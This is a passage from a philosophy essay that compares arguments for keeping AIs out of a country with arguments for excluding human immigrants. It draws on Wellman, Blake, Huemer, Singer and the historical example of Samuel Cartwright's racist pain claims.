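Critics who object that AIs may be too numerous or have hostile norms can consistently oppose nativism. Immigrants have mostly come in modest numbers and moved toward the norms of their new countries, and nobody knows whether AIs would do the same. But these critics have to accept that their reasons would also count against a human group that came in very large numbers or kept hostile norms.

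Critics who rely on freedom of association have a harder time distinguishing AIs from immigrants. Wellman accepts that a state may refuse nearly everyone, but many people who want to keep AIs out would be horrified to see their country turn away refugees. These critics could add a rule against racial exclusion, which the philosopher Michael Blake defends on the ground that excluding a race insults the country's existing citizens of that race. No citizens are AIs, so this rule would protect immigrants without protecting AIs. But it would also let a country with no Jewish citizens refuse Jewish refugees, which few people would accept.

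People who side with humans over AIs have to explain why loyalty may stop at the species but not at the nation. Huemer thinks national loyalty is a prejudice, and that Americans now feel about their country much as earlier generations felt about their race. One answer is that loyalty to humanity includes every immigrant, and opponents of nativism have usually appealed to that loyalty. This explains why it doesn't lead to nativism, but does not show that it is fair to beings outside humanity, an objection Singer would also make about animals.

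A nativist cannot use the claim that AIs lack moral status against immigrants, but people have made similar claims about other humans. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright described a supposed disease of Black people that made their skin partly insensitive to pain. He was writing for slaveholders, who had reason to want it to be true. Companies that own AIs have a financial interest in believing that their products feel nothing, so Hidalgo's warning about bias applies to them too. But Cartwright's readers could see that the people they whipped were in pain. An AI's talk of pain may come only from its training on human writing, so even an unbiased judge might be unable to tell whether it feels any.
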